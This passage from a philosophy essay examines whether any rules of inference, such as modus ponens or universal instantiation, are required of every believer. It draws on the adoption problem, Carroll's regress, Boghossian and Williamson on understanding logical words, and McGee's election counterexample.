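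The model is about human thinking, but only the amount of effort it assigns to each rule ties it to humans. If modus ponens took eleven units of effort and modus tollens took two, an agent with ten units available could use modus tollens five times but could never use modus ponens. The cluster view allows for such an agent, and the model can describe one, but it cannot show that the agent would have beliefs. Hoek also complains that theories based on rules of inference give no guidance about which rules should take little or no effort. These theories also struggle to explain why anyone who believes it is 8:30 pm also believes it is evening, since the two sentences have no simple logical form in common.

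Difficulty may also depend on how much a reasoner has to keep in mind at once. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, assume that people can think about and connect only a limited number of pieces of information. A homeowner may know every fact relevant to refinancing a mortgage and still not see what follows from them. If so, a creature that could hold only one belief in mind at a time could infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", but could not apply modus ponens to two separate beliefs.

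De Benedetto and Marra (2024) show in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations* that the same rule can be feasible to apply in one case and not in another. An author who believes each sentence of a three-sentence book can easily believe that all three are true. If the book has a thousand sentences, the author cannot hold them all in mind at once, and nobody would blame the author for not concluding that they are all true. The logical form hardly changes, but the longer book demands more of the author's attention. They conclude that feasibility depends on the reasoner's mind and surroundings, whereas logic determines only whether an inference is sound.

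### Why some conclusions come at once

Dogramaci approaches difficulty from the reasoner's point of view. He asks why he can infer some consequences of his beliefs immediately but not others. What he already knows implies that the first ten digits of π include more odd digits than even ones, but he can't tell that they do without working it out or being told. He wants an explanation that he could give himself while reasoning, so he leaves aside causes that only a psychologist could discover.

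Dogramaci rejects the natural suggestion, which he traces to Descartes, that an inference is immediate when the reasoner recognises that the conclusion follows from the premises. One reason is an objection by the philosopher Paul Boghossian. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that if it rains the dam will break. On Descartes's view, they can infer that the dam will break because they recognise that if both beliefs are true, it will break. But this recognition only gives them another "if" statement, which is no help unless they can already draw conclusions from "if" statements, and in that case the original one was enough.

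Dogramaci's own objection is based on reasoning that starts with a supposition. A student who has never seen the rule can work out that if "h or both i and j" is true, then so are "h or i" and "h or j". The student supposes the first statement, considers each alternative in turn, and finds that the other two follow either way. The student uses no earlier beliefs as premises. On Descartes's view, the student would have to reach the rule by recognising that it follows from no premises, which leaves out the suppositions the student reasoned from.

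Dogramaci instead proposes that the reasoner has what he calls a conditional intuition. Given the premises, or some reasoning from suppositions, the conclusion seems true and the reasoner feels drawn to believe it. The reasoner doesn't have to think about how the premises and conclusion are logically related.

This account covers any reasoner with the right kind of conscious experience, but it gives no ranking of difficulty that holds for all of them, because the conclusions that are easy can differ from one reasoner to another. Dogramaci points out that the mathematician Ramanujan might have been able to infer facts about the digits of π immediately from the same knowledge that other people have. The account also does not explain why people have such an intuition about dolphins and not about π. Explaining that would require the psychology that Dogramaci sets aside.

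### Difficulty as the need for new questions

Hoek's theory comes closest to giving a set of easy steps that all rational believers share. It starts from a puzzle about a common view of belief, on which the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it would be true. On this view, two beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations are the same belief. Suppose that "p" implies "q". Then "p" and "p and q" are true in the same situations, so anyone who believes "p" also believes "p and q". If people who believe a conjunction also believe each of its parts, this person believes "q" too. People would therefore believe everything that any one of their beliefs implies. For example, Joe would know how many eggs he had as soon as he had counted the cartons.

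To avoid this result, Hoek proposes that a belief is an answer to a particular question. A question divides the possibilities into groups. In an ordinary year, "What date is it?" divides them into 365 and "What month is it?" into 12. Each month consists of whole dates, so the question about the month is part of the question about the date. Someone who believes that it is 13 March therefore already believes that it is March. A belief automatically includes only the answers it gives to parts of its own question. To draw any other consequence, the believer has to take up a new question, and Hoek describes three obstacles to doing so.

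A believer may miss a consequence of their beliefs because they cannot ask the question it answers. King William believed that England could avoid war with France, which implies that it could avoid nuclear war with France. He had no concept of nuclear war, so he did not believe the second claim. The question may also be too big. A visitor who knows the way from the hotel to the square, from the square to the museum and from the museum to a restaurant may still be unable to find a short way back. That requires a view about the layout of the whole city, which London taxi drivers train for years to acquire. Finally, the believer may not think of the right question. Anyone could solve the puzzle about Jack, Kate and George after being asked whether Kate is married.

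How hard these obstacles are to overcome depends on the believer's concepts, capacity and habits. A belief's free consequences are the same for everyone, because whether one question is part of another does not depend on who is asking. Hoek's theory requires every minimally rational believer to hold these consequences, which include more than the results of conjunction elimination.

Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and also that either it is not raining or the dam will break. The second belief answers a larger question about both the rain and the dam. "Is it raining?" is part of that question, so Hoek requires the believer's view of the larger question to take account of the rain. The only possibility left is that it is raining and the dam will break. "Will the dam break?" is also part of the larger question, so the believer already believes that it will. If "if p then q" means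 "not p or q", this is modus ponens. The same reasoning covers modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism.

On this theory, every minimally rational believer who believes the premises also believes the conclusion for four of the five rules, but not for universal instantiation. In Hoek's example, Emma thinks that the car keys are nowhere in the house, but she may have no belief about whether they are in the second drawer of the cabinet by the front door, because she has not considered that drawer.

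This looks like a large core, but the theory does not show that every agent must have it. Hoek defines minimal rationality this way and finds it plausible that normal adult humans mostly meet the definition. He suggests that people with split brains may fall short of it, though they presumably still have beliefs. The theory also makes modus ponens and modus tollens equally effortless, although experiments show that people find modus tollens harder. Hoek could reply that the ordinary "if" means more than "not p or q", but then his theory would no longer show that modus ponens with the ordinary "if" is effortless.

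## Can a reasoner get a missing inference from the ones it has?

An agent that lacks a rule of inference can sometimes reach the same conclusions by using other rules. For example, the villager who cannot use modus ponens can still work out that she is in danger if she can rewrite "if p then q" as "not p or q", add a double negation to get from "p" to "not not p", and then use disjunctive syllogism.

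1. If it rains, the dam will break. (Premise)
2. It is raining. (Premise)
3. Either it is not raining or the dam will break. (Rewriting 1)
4. It is not the case that it is not raining. (Double negation, from 2)
5. The dam will break. (Disjunctive syllogism, from 3 and 4)

For her, modus ponens is a derived rule, because she can get the same results from her other rules. Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, mentions a different derivation, which considers the two halves of line 3 in turn. The first half, that it is not raining, contradicts line 2, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the dam will break. The second half is that the dam will break, so the conclusion follows in both cases.

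Whether the villager still lacks modus ponens depends on what counts as having it. Nava counts something as an inference only if the reasoner makes it in one mental step. Irene, who is learning chess, knows how knights move but has to work out each time which squares her knight can reach, while an experienced player sees them immediately. By this standard the villager lacks modus ponens, just as Irene can't yet use the knight rule. But someone predicting whether the villager will run needs to know only whether she will reach line 5 in time.

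### How derived rules change the count

If an agent has an inference whenever it can reach the conclusion by some route, not all 32 profiles of ability from the five-rule count are possible. Suppose every agent can rewrite "if" as "or" and back, swap the two sides of an "or", and add or remove double negations. Then an agent that has modus ponens, modus tollens or disjunctive syllogism can get the other two. So every agent has all three or none, and it can have either, both or neither of conjunction elimination and universal instantiation, which leaves 2³ = 8 profiles.

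| What an agent must have | Profiles that pass | Compulsory rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rule, no matter which | 7 | None |
| At least two rules, no matter which | 5 | None |
| At least three rules, no matter which | 4 | Modus ponens, modus tollens, disjunctive syllogism |
| Modus ponens or modus tollens, or both | 4 | Modus ponens, modus tollens, disjunctive syllogism |

The last two requirements made no rule compulsory when the five abilities were independent. Now an agent without modus ponens can have at most two rules, so requiring any three makes modus ponens compulsory. A defender of the core view could therefore derive a core from a requirement that names no rule.

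The argument is weakest in assuming that every agent can do the rewriting. Rewriting is itself a kind of inference, and the cluster view allows an agent to lack it. Rewriting "or" as "if" is also doubtful as a guide to ordinary speech. On a dry day it is true that either it is not raining or the moon will fall, but few people would conclude that if it rains, the moon will fall. The villager only needs to rewrite "if" as "or", which is safer. An agent that could not rewrite at all might have disjunctive syllogism and still be unable to infer anything from "if it rains, the dam will break".

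### What chaining requires

Lines 3 and 4 help the villager only if she can reason from them. She has to keep both in mind, which Jones failed to do with the two results of a long derivation. She also has to notice that they fit the pattern of disjunctive syllogism, with "it is not raining" in place of "p". Finally, she has to use two statements she has just concluded as premises. The principle behind this last step, which logicians call cut, is that if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C.

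She can get from lines 3 and 4 to line 5 without applying modus ponens to "if lines 3 and 4 are true, line 5 is true". If every step needed an extra argument like this, so would the steps of the extra argument, and she would never conclude anything.

Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, treat cut and modus ponens as having similar roles. Modus ponens applies to "if" statements in the reasoner's own language, whereas cut applies to what follows from what. An agent could therefore chain its inferences without being able to use an ordinary "if". It may not even need to be able to chain them to reason. A creature that could never build on its own conclusions might still see a dam crack and conclude that it should run.

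### Achilles and the tortoise

Lewis Carroll published the best-known version of this regress in 1895, as a dialogue in which Achilles tries to get a tortoise to draw a conclusion. Carroll's example came from geometry, but the dam example also works. The tortoise accepts that it is raining (A) and that if it rains, the dam will break (B), but it does not yet accept that the dam will break (Z).

Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true. The tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. So Achilles proposes D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. The tortoise accepts that too. After a hundred additions, it has 102 premises and has not concluded Z.

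Every statement Achilles adds is true, and the tortoise believes all of them. But it lacks the ability to go from premises to a conclusion, and no further premise will give it that ability. Boghossian's objection to Descartes relied on the same point. A reasoner can also use a rule without having it as a premise, as the resolution prover does.

Quine used the regress in 1936 against the idea that logic is true by convention. As Cohnitz and Nicolai explain, a convention about logic has to be general, since it covers infinitely many statements. People would need logic to work out what the convention implies about any one statement, so logic cannot come from the conventions alone.

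### Harry and the ravens

Quine later suggested that people could revise the laws of logic for much the same reasons they revise scientific theories. Kripke (2024) uses the regress to argue against this suggestion in *The Question of Logic*, a 1974 lecture that long circulated unpublished. Romina Padró, who later published as Romina Birman, developed the argument in her 2015 dissertation and named it the adoption problem.

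Padró's main character is Harry, who has never used universal instantiation. In Kripke's version of the story, such a person believes that all ravens are black but does not conclude that a raven he cannot see, in a dark room, is black. A friend tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He accepts this because he trusts the friend, and he agrees that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is an instance of it. When asked about the raven, he is still not sure whether it is black.

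In *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, Fiore (2022) says that Harry adopts the principle only if he has not reasoned in accordance with it before, accepts it, and then starts to reason in accordance with it because he has accepted it. Fiore assumes that Harry is good at modus ponens. The reasoning Harry would need goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever accepts a universal statement should accept each of its instances. (The principle)
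2. So if Harry accepts "all ravens are black", he should accept each of its instances. (Universal instantiation, from 1)
3. Harry accepts "all ravens are black". (Premise)
4. So he should accept each of its instances. (Modus ponens, from 2 and 3)
5. So if "this raven is black" is an instance, he should accept it. (Universal instantiation, from 4)
6. "This raven is black" is an instance. (Premise)
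7. So he should accept "this raven is black". (Modus ponens, from 5 and 6)

Harry cannot get from line 1 to line 2, or from line 4 to line 5, because each step is an instance of the rule he lacks. If he could take these steps, he would not need to adopt the rule.

The argument for modus ponens is similar. Suppose Harry can use universal instantiation but not modus ponens, and a friend tells him to accept "q" whenever he accepts both "p" and "if p then q". He accepts "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark". He can work out that if he accepts these two statements, he should accept "it is dark". He does accept them, but he needs modus ponens to conclude that he should accept "it is dark".

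### Which rules does the problem cover?

The argument does not apply to every rule. Suppose someone lacks disjunctive syllogism, and a friend explains that for any two statements, if "the first or the second" is true and the denial of the first is true, then the second is true. The learner wants to know where the keys are and believes they are in the coat or the car, and that they are not in the coat. Nava lists six abilities such a learner uses to apply a stated rule.

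| Ability | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|
| Universal instantiation | Applies the general rule to "the keys are in the coat" and "the keys are in the car" |
| Syntactic competence | Recognises "the keys are not in the coat" as the denial of "the keys are in the coat" |
| Truth introduction | Goes from each premise to the claim that the premise is true |
| Adjunction (from "p" and "q", infer "p and q") | Joins the two claims about truth with "and" |
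| Modus ponens | Infers that "the keys are in the car" is true |
| Truth elimination | Goes from there to the keys being in the car |

Of the five rules, the problem covers only universal instantiation and modus ponens, because rules of inference are general and usually conditional. To use the statement of a rule, a learner has to apply it to a case and then detach the conclusion. The learner can reach the right answer without disjunctive syllogism, modus tollens or conjunction elimination.

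Philosophers disagree about how much further the problem extends. Kripke added adjunction and the law of non-contradiction (that a statement and its denial cannot both be true). *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil 2025) reports that Suki Finn restricts the problem to modus ponens and universal instantiation, which Finn calls self-governing because following either rule requires using it. On Finn's view, people can adopt every other logical rule. Péter Susanszky modifies Finn's argument to cover adjunction as well.

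Fairbank and Hlobil show that the problem arises from four claims that cannot all be true:

- **Rationality.** To adopt a principle rationally, a person who could not reason in accordance with it must start to do so in virtue of accepting it.
- **Inference dependence.** The person can do this only by first using the principle as a premise in another inference.
- **Fundamentality.** For some principles, that other inference is an instance of the same principle.
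- **Logical choice.** People can rationally adopt any logical principle.

### Could Harry learn in some other way?

Hearing the principle might cause Harry to start making the inference. Defenders of the adoption problem can admit this, but they would ask how the change differs from one caused by a pill or a blow to the head. Their claim is about what Harry could do on the basis of accepting the principle. How he gets the ability matters less for the cluster view, because he would have it even if it came from a blow to the head.

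Devitt and Roberts (2023) defend a Quinean view in *Changing Our Logic*. As Fairbank and Hlobil describe their answer, inference is a practical skill, and Harry's trouble is an instance of the general difficulty of moving from knowing that something is so to knowing how to do something. He could learn with a coach who tells him what to infer and when, until he can do it alone. This answer gives up the requirement that accepting the principle be enough by itself for him to make the inference.

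Practice can change what people do without their reasoning from a description of it, as when a child learns to ride a bicycle. If practice can do the same for inference, Harry can acquire universal instantiation through coaching, even though nobody can give it to him by stating it. Since he can't apply general rules, coaching would fail if he had to treat each correction as a general rule and apply it to the next raven, but a coach need not rely on his doing that.

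In *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024), Boghossian and Wright find two gaps in the original argument. First, it assumes that Harry must have the ability before he hears the principle, and they ask why hearing it could not give him all the steps at once. Second, it assumes that people follow a rule by inferring what to do from a statement of it. A tennis player may decide to approach the net after a first serve and stay back after a second. During the match, the player acts on this plan without inferring what it requires. Perhaps Harry could follow a rule of inference in the same way.

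These objections leave adoption possible but don't explain how it would happen. Fairbank and Hlobil observe that philosophers have struggled to say what an accepted principle could contribute if nobody reasons from it. Boghossian and Wright then argue for a different adoption problem, which doesn't depend on either assumption.

Their version concerns how Harry understands the principle. Any statement of universal instantiation has to use "all", "every" or an equivalent. If Harry's understanding of "all" already committed him to instantiating, he would only discover a commitment he already had. If it did not, he would understand the new statement in his old way and would find no new instruction in it. They think this difficulty could affect all the standard logical words, including "and", "or" and "not".

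Nava replies that a learner's other abilities can make up for what the word does not yet convey. Someone can learn from the sentence "if an f-stop is lowered, the depth of field becomes shallower" even if that connection wasn't part of what they meant by "f-stop", because they can use modus ponens to infer the second half of the sentence from the first. Nava also thinks that far fewer words are affected, since the rules for "not", for example, can mention the word without using it. The learner looking for the keys was in this position with "or". This reply works well for a learner who has other ways of applying the statement, but it doesn't help Harry, who cannot apply any general statement to a case.

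### Does Harry need the whole rule?

Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that Harry needs much less than universal instantiation. He needs to be able to substitute particular expressions into a pattern. Given "from 'all Fs are G' it follows that this F is G", he has to put "raven" for "F" and "black" for "G". They call this schematic substitution and think that anyone who speaks a language can do it. Someone who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam", because they can take a sentence apart and rearrange the pieces. If Harry can substitute and can also detach a conclusion, he can adopt universal instantiation.

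This changes what is wrong with Harry in Kripke's story. He speaks fluently, so on Cohnitz and Nicolai's account he should be able to see that the principle covers his belief about ravens, and his hesitation would be hard to explain. But they replace one candidate for a compulsory ability with another, schematic substitution, which they think all reasoning presupposes. Their argument is about speakers, so it does not show that a creature without language, such as Cherniak's child who is too young to speak, needs this ability. They also accept that someone who started with no inferential abilities could not adopt modus ponens in its full form.

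Nava goes further and concludes that every familiar rule of logic can be adopted. On this view, adoption is a gradual process, like Irene's progress at chess. Irene begins by working out each knight move from the stated rule, using inferences she already has. After enough practice, she no longer needs the statement. The abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, describes the ability to use the rule as "the outcome at the end of the process".

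Irene can learn a general rule in this way if she already has a restricted version of it. Suppose she can use modus ponens only when neither part of the "if" statement contains another "if". She believes that the alarm is ringing, and that if the alarm is ringing, then if the door is locked, the guard has left. She cannot infer from these that if the door is locked, the guard has left. Then a friend tells her that for any two statements, if the first is true and "if the first, then the second" is true, the second is true.

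When Irene applies this to her two beliefs, she gets a new "if" statement about whether certain sentences are true. Those sentences contain "if", but the new statement only quotes them, so it is simple enough for her restricted rule. She infers that the sentence "if the door is locked, the guard has left" is true, and therefore that if the door is locked, the guard has left. With enough practice she will do this in one step.

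The same method works for a learner who refuses to apply universal statements to names that refer to nothing, such as "Pegasus". The full rule is stated as a claim about words, and the word "Pegasus" exists even though the horse does not, so the learner can apply the rule to the word.

Nava argues that there is no smallest version of modus ponens that a learner must start from. Learning takes only a finite number of examples, and many different sets would do, but the set cannot be empty. Nava concedes that the argument against adoption still works for someone who lacks every version of one of the six abilities, as Harry does. Nava's answer explains how most logicians could change their logic, since they nearly always want to restrict a rule or restore one, but it does not explain how Harry could gain the ability he lacks.

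Fiore recommends a different definition of adoption, on which universal instantiation and modus ponens are sometimes adoptable. This changes what counts as adopting a rule, but Harry still cannot get from line 1 to line 2. More usefully here, Fiore remarks in passing that the general statement of a rule can use either "if" or "entails". A learner can apply the "if" version by modus ponens and the "entails" version by a separate rule for "entails". Fiore assumes only that each learner has at least one of these two rules.

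An agent could therefore lack modus ponens and still learn it by being told. A friend would say that "p" and "if p then q" together entail "q", and the agent would infer the conclusion using its rule for "entails". The villager could also learn it, since she can infer a conclusion by disjunctive syllogism. The argument that nobody can adopt modus ponens applies only to agents who lack both the rule and every substitute for it.

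### What a gap that telling cannot fill would prove

If nobody can acquire universal instantiation by being told about it, it does not follow that every agent has it. Similarly, nobody can learn to read from a written manual alone, because using the manual requires reading, but some people still can't read. Harry lacks universal instantiation when the story begins, so he would be the kind of agent that the cluster view says is possible, and his case does not support the core view.

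Harry would also pass Cherniak's test for believers. He is good at modus ponens, so he can conclude that the dam will break, and he can run away. But he cannot learn from general instructions. If a friend tells him how knights move, he cannot apply this to the knight in front of him. He also cannot fill other gaps in his logic by hearing the rules. His missing ability therefore limits him more than a missing disjunctive syllogism would, but that does not mean he has no beliefs.

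Finn's point that rules are general and conditional would support a core if every inference required the reasoner to apply a stated rule, because every reasoner would then need universal instantiation and modus ponens, or substitutes for them. But Carroll's regress counts against this picture because, as Boghossian and Wright point out, a reasoner would have to make infinitely many inferences to make one. Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, also questions whether basic logical principles have a fundamental role in how people infer.

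Kripke claims more broadly that people need to reason to understand or evaluate any system of logic, so they cannot acquire all their reasoning by choosing a system. This means a learner must start with some inferential abilities, which may be innate or come from growing up among people who reason, but it does not mean that all learners must start with the same ones.

Harry is a counterexample to the core view only if his story makes sense. Fairbank and Hlobil note that some philosophers think understanding a logical word is being able to reason with it. On that view, Harry does not understand "all", so he may never have believed that all ravens are black.

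## Must anyone who understands "if" use modus ponens?

The story of the villager below the dam assumes that she believes that if it rains, the dam will break, but cannot use modus ponens. If Harry does not understand "all", the villager may not understand "if" either. She would then never have had both premises in mind. The most promising argument for the core view generalises this suspicion:

1. Nobody can believe that if it rains, the dam will break without having the concept *if*.
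2. Nobody can have the concept *if* without being disposed to use modus ponens.
3. So nobody who lacks modus ponens can believe that if it rains, the dam will break.

Few philosophers would deny line 1. Concepts are the constituents of thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* puts it, so a thinker who lacks a concept lacks every thought that contains it. Line 2 depends on a view about what gives logical words their meaning. In the version the philosopher Corine Besson describes, two rules fix the meaning of "if". Conditional proof lets anyone who can get from the supposition that p to the conclusion that q accept "if p then q". Modus ponens lets anyone who accepts both "if p then q" and p conclude q. Suppose someone said every morning that if it rained, the dam would break, but never expected it to break when it rained. A listener might well wonder what they meant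 by "if".

### Peacocke's condition for "and"

Christopher Peacocke gave an exact condition of this kind for "and", which Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, quotes. Conjunction is the concept C that a thinker can have only by finding three kinds of step "primitively compelling", and by finding them so because of their form:

- from "p" and "q" to "p C q"
- from "p C q" to "p"
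- from "p C q" to "q"

A step is primitively compelling for a thinker if:

- the thinker finds it compelling;
- this is not because the thinker has inferred it from other premises or principles;
- to have the concept, the thinker need not treat the correctness of the step as depending on anything else.

The word "primitively" keeps expert knowledge out of the concept. A logician knows many surprising truths about conjunction that nobody has to know to understand "and". The clause about form excludes someone who has only memorised that "cold and wet" goes with "cold".

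Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, suggests that a similar condition could hold for "all", involving the step from "all Fs are G" to "this F is G", which Harry cannot take. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* argues that Peacocke's account is circular. It also questions whether people find any steps primitively compelling, and whether anyone can separate the steps that make up a concept from those that rest on beliefs about the facts.

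### Blind but blameless reasoning

Boghossian arrived at a similar view by asking when a deduction justifies its conclusion. In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a 2003 exchange with Williamson, he gives the example of reading in a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees on the calendar that today is the 20th and concludes that she is playing.

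The reasoner is not justified just because the inference is valid. By Fermat's last theorem, if x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, it follows that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. But someone who drew that conclusion without having heard of any proof would have no justification for it. Boghossian also cannot require people to know, by reflection, that their premises support their conclusion. To apply the general knowledge that modus ponens is valid to the concert example, the reasoner would need to use modus ponens, which starts Carroll's regress again. So some reasoning must be blameless even though it is blind, meaning that the reasoner has no further grounds for trusting it.

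He first proposes that a thinker may blamelessly use a pattern of inference in this way if and only if having one of the concepts in it requires inferring by that pattern. Nobody can fault a thinker for not checking an inference beforehand if the thinker could not have had the thoughts involved without being willing to make it.

The condition is too permissive. "Boche" is an old insult for Germans, and on one account having the concept means being willing to infer "boche" from "German" and "cruel" from "boche". But having the concept does not entitle anyone to conclude that Germans are cruel. Boghossian therefore excludes as defective any concept that builds in a claim about the world when it could have left that claim open. Physicists can have the concept *neutrino* without believing in neutrinos, because they need only accept that *if* anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. Nobody can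 make the concept *if* conditional in the same way, because the conditional version would have to use *if*. His final principle is that thinkers are entitled to infer by any rules written into the possession conditions for a non-defective concept.

Boghossian applies this argument to modus ponens only "if the conditional is one of your primitive logical constants", meaning one that a person does not construct from others. He thinks a person must have some basic logical concepts to consider other theories without accepting them, but he has no systematic account of which ones.

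### Experts who reject simple inferences

Timothy Williamson denies that understanding a word ever requires accepting a particular statement or inference. The course handout *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) summarises two of his cases, which concern the sentence "every vixen is a vixen". Peter rejects the sentence because he thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there are Fs, and he believes a conspiracy theory on which there are no foxes. Stephen has a theory of vagueness on which some instances of the generalisation are neither true nor false, and he concludes that the sentence is neither. Either man could have published articles on the logic of "every" and could insist that he means by it what everyone else means. Williamson concludes that a wrong theory of a word is not enough to change what one means by it.

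An expert could reject conjunction elimination in much the same way. Suppose Bob is alive and his hair is thinning, and a logician thinks "Bob is bald" is neither true nor false. The logician also thinks that a compound statement is neither true nor false whenever one of its parts is, and that people may accept anything that is not false. This logician will accept "Bob is dead and Bob is bald" but reject "Bob is dead".

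Williamson's deviant logician Simon accepts statements that are neither true nor false. Boghossian objects that Simon may not be accepting them as true, and so may not be an example of someone who takes "p and q" to be true but refuses to infer "p". *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* concludes that Simon is not an intelligible counterexample. Williamson defends the case in *Reply to Boghossian on the A Priori and the Analytic*.

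### McGee's election

Williamson also had a real example. The logician Vann McGee argued in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985) that the rule sometimes fails. Just before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

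1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, they should conclude that if Reagan does not win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, since Carter was much more likely than Anderson to beat Reagan.

The problem is clearer with invented figures in which Reagan has a 90% chance of winning, Carter 9% and Anderson 1%. We can measure confidence in an "if" statement by how likely its second half is, supposing the first half is true.

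| Statement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will | 100% |
| A Republican will win | 91% |
| If Reagan does not win, Anderson will | 10% |

The last figure is Anderson's 1% chance of winning divided by the 10% chance that Reagan loses. Confidence falls from 91% to 10% between premises and conclusion, much more than the small drop one might expect.

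Reading "if p then q" as "not p or q" removes the difficulty. The conclusion then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is 91% likely. McGee replies that this is not what "if" means in English, because nobody who had seen the polls would have agreed that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would.

All McGee's counterexamples have one "if" statement inside another. He thinks there is every reason to trust modus ponens for simple conditionals, but he sees a conflict between the unrestricted rule and exportation, the step from "if p and q, then r" to "if p, then if q then r". Together they lead from "not p or q" to "if p then q":

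1. If (not p or q) and p, then q. (Because the second half follows logically from the first)
2. If not p or q, then if p then q. (Exportation, from 1)
3. Not p or q. (Premise)
4. If p then q. (Modus ponens, from 2 and 3)

If p is "it is raining", line 3 is true on any dry day, so the proof would show that if it rains, the moon will fall. McGee blocks the proof by restricting modus ponens at line 4, whereas Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals keeps modus ponens and gives up exportation. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) note that philosophers still argue about the examples. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* argues that a slightly modified election case is really a problem for the idea that people may believe whatever is probable enough.

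Williamson's argument does not depend on whether McGee is right. If he is, people who understand "if" should reject some instances of modus ponens. If he is wrong, as most philosophers think, he still understands "if" while rejecting some instances. Either way, understanding the word does not require accepting every instance of the rule. But McGee does not lack modus ponens. His position is close to Irene's when she could use it only with simple conditionals, and he would certainly run from the dam. A defender of the core view can therefore require modus ponens only for simple conditionals, a requirement that McGee's example does not challenge.

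### Refusing an inference and losing it

Someone can reject a rule in theory and still reason by it. In *The Epistemology of Logic*, Martin separates the ability to make logical inferences reliably from being justified in endorsing a logic. Williamson's experts and McGee may still have that ability. Boghossian similarly suggests that an expert with doubts about conjunction elimination may find it uncompelling once she has considered her theory, yet still be disposed to find it compelling when she considers it on its own.

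In *Debating the A Priori* (2020), which he wrote with Boghossian, Williamson accepts that people can hold back a disposition without losing it, as a prisoner in handcuffs may still be disposed to hit out. But he argues that an expert could lose the disposition too. This expert, whom Boghossian calls Vanna, first decides that conjunction elimination is problematic in some remote field such as quantum mechanics, though she still feels inclined to use it. Years later she no longer feels that inclination. According to Williamson, she still understands "and", since she remembers what it was like to make the inference, expects other people to make it and can explain to them why she thinks they are wrong.

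Boghossian replies that Vanna could have lost the disposition in two ways. If she has lost it only because of her theory, she may still find the inference compelling on its own, so she is not a counterexample. If she no longer finds it compelling even on its own, she may have replaced *and* with a closely related concept, just as "simultaneous" came to express a different concept in special relativity. He argues that nobody would say a child had learned "and" if the child had no views about logic and, from the start, saw no reason to infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear".

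Williamson's last reply in the book, *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), compares Vanna to a novice in mathematics who can gradually stop feeling tempted by a certain mistake without losing a concept. The comparison does not settle his disagreement with Boghossian, who thinks that feeling drawn to conjunction elimination is part of understanding "and". No one supposes that the novice's temptation helped them to understand the concept.

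Wright (2023), reviewing the book in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, thinks both sides asked for too much. Grasping a concept means knowing how to use it correctly, and a person can know this without being disposed to do it. Someone can understand an insult perfectly and have no inclination to apply it to anyone. Wright allows that basic logical concepts may require a closer connection between understanding and use.

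Even if Wright is right about "if", it does not follow that someone who understands it may be *unable* to use modus ponens. The core and cluster views disagree about ability, but most of this debate is about willingness. Vanna can presumably work out what other people would conclude from "Mary ate the apple and the pear". She refuses to draw the conclusion herself, whereas an agent who lacked conjunction elimination could not draw it even if she wanted to.

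### What counts as inferring?

Boghossian later doubted his 2003 argument, which assumed that philosophers understood well enough what inferring is. In *What is inference?* (2012), he warns that a correct account of inference threatens to undermine his earlier explanation of why people are entitled to basic inferences. He now requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to believe the conclusion because of this. That might cause trouble because a thinker who takes "if p then q" and "p" to support "q" seems already to understand "if", so a disposition to make such inferences can hardly be what gives the thinker that understanding.

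Valaris reports in *What Reasoning Might Be* that Boghossian came to treat following a rule as a basic mental capacity that philosophers cannot analyse further. Broome (2012) agrees that at the most basic level people must follow rules without relying on a belief about what they should do. By 2020 Boghossian had also concluded that any full account of a priori justification must appeal to intuitions. He still holds that some inferences are part of understanding a concept, but he distinguishes these from conclusions that a person works out on the basis of that understanding. For example, a person can understand "quadrilateral" as a closed figure with four sides before working out that all quadrilaterals have four interior angles. Only the inferences that are part of understanding a concept could support the core view.

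Valaris denies that reasoning consists in following rules. On his account, understanding a statement means being able to pick out the possible situations in which it is true. Someone may have this ability and believe both "p" and "if p then q" without believing "q", because the situations people have in mind are often incomplete.

### A speaker who cannot infer

Paolo Casalegno's example comes much closer to what the cluster view needs. In it, Mary has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences, but she can look at a scene and correctly say "the box is red and the book is blue". Casalegno thinks she knows what "and" means. By Cherniak's standard, Mary has no beliefs, since she never infers anything. But the cluster view needs only a milder case, in which Mary reasons well except that she cannot infer "the box is red" from "the box is red and the book is blue".

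Boghossian answered Casalegno in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012) and made several further replies in 2020. In one, he says that his claim is about full mastery of a concept, and that a person may have a concept without mastering it. This protects his claim about mastery but weakens the argument for the core view. Many people believe that they have a mortgage without having mastered the concept of a mortgage. If the villager can have the concept *if* in the same way, she can believe that if it rains, the dam will break, whether or not she can use modus ponens.

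He also asks what scene could show that someone understands "if". One answer, suggested by Valaris's account, is that we could show the villager two pictures of rain, one with a broken dam and the other with a dam that has held. If she can say that "if it rains, the dam will break" is false in the second picture, she has some grasp of the statement. She might still be unable to infer from the statement and the sight of rain that a dam she cannot see will break. It would be odd to say that "if" means nothing to her, though this does not prove that she fully understands it.

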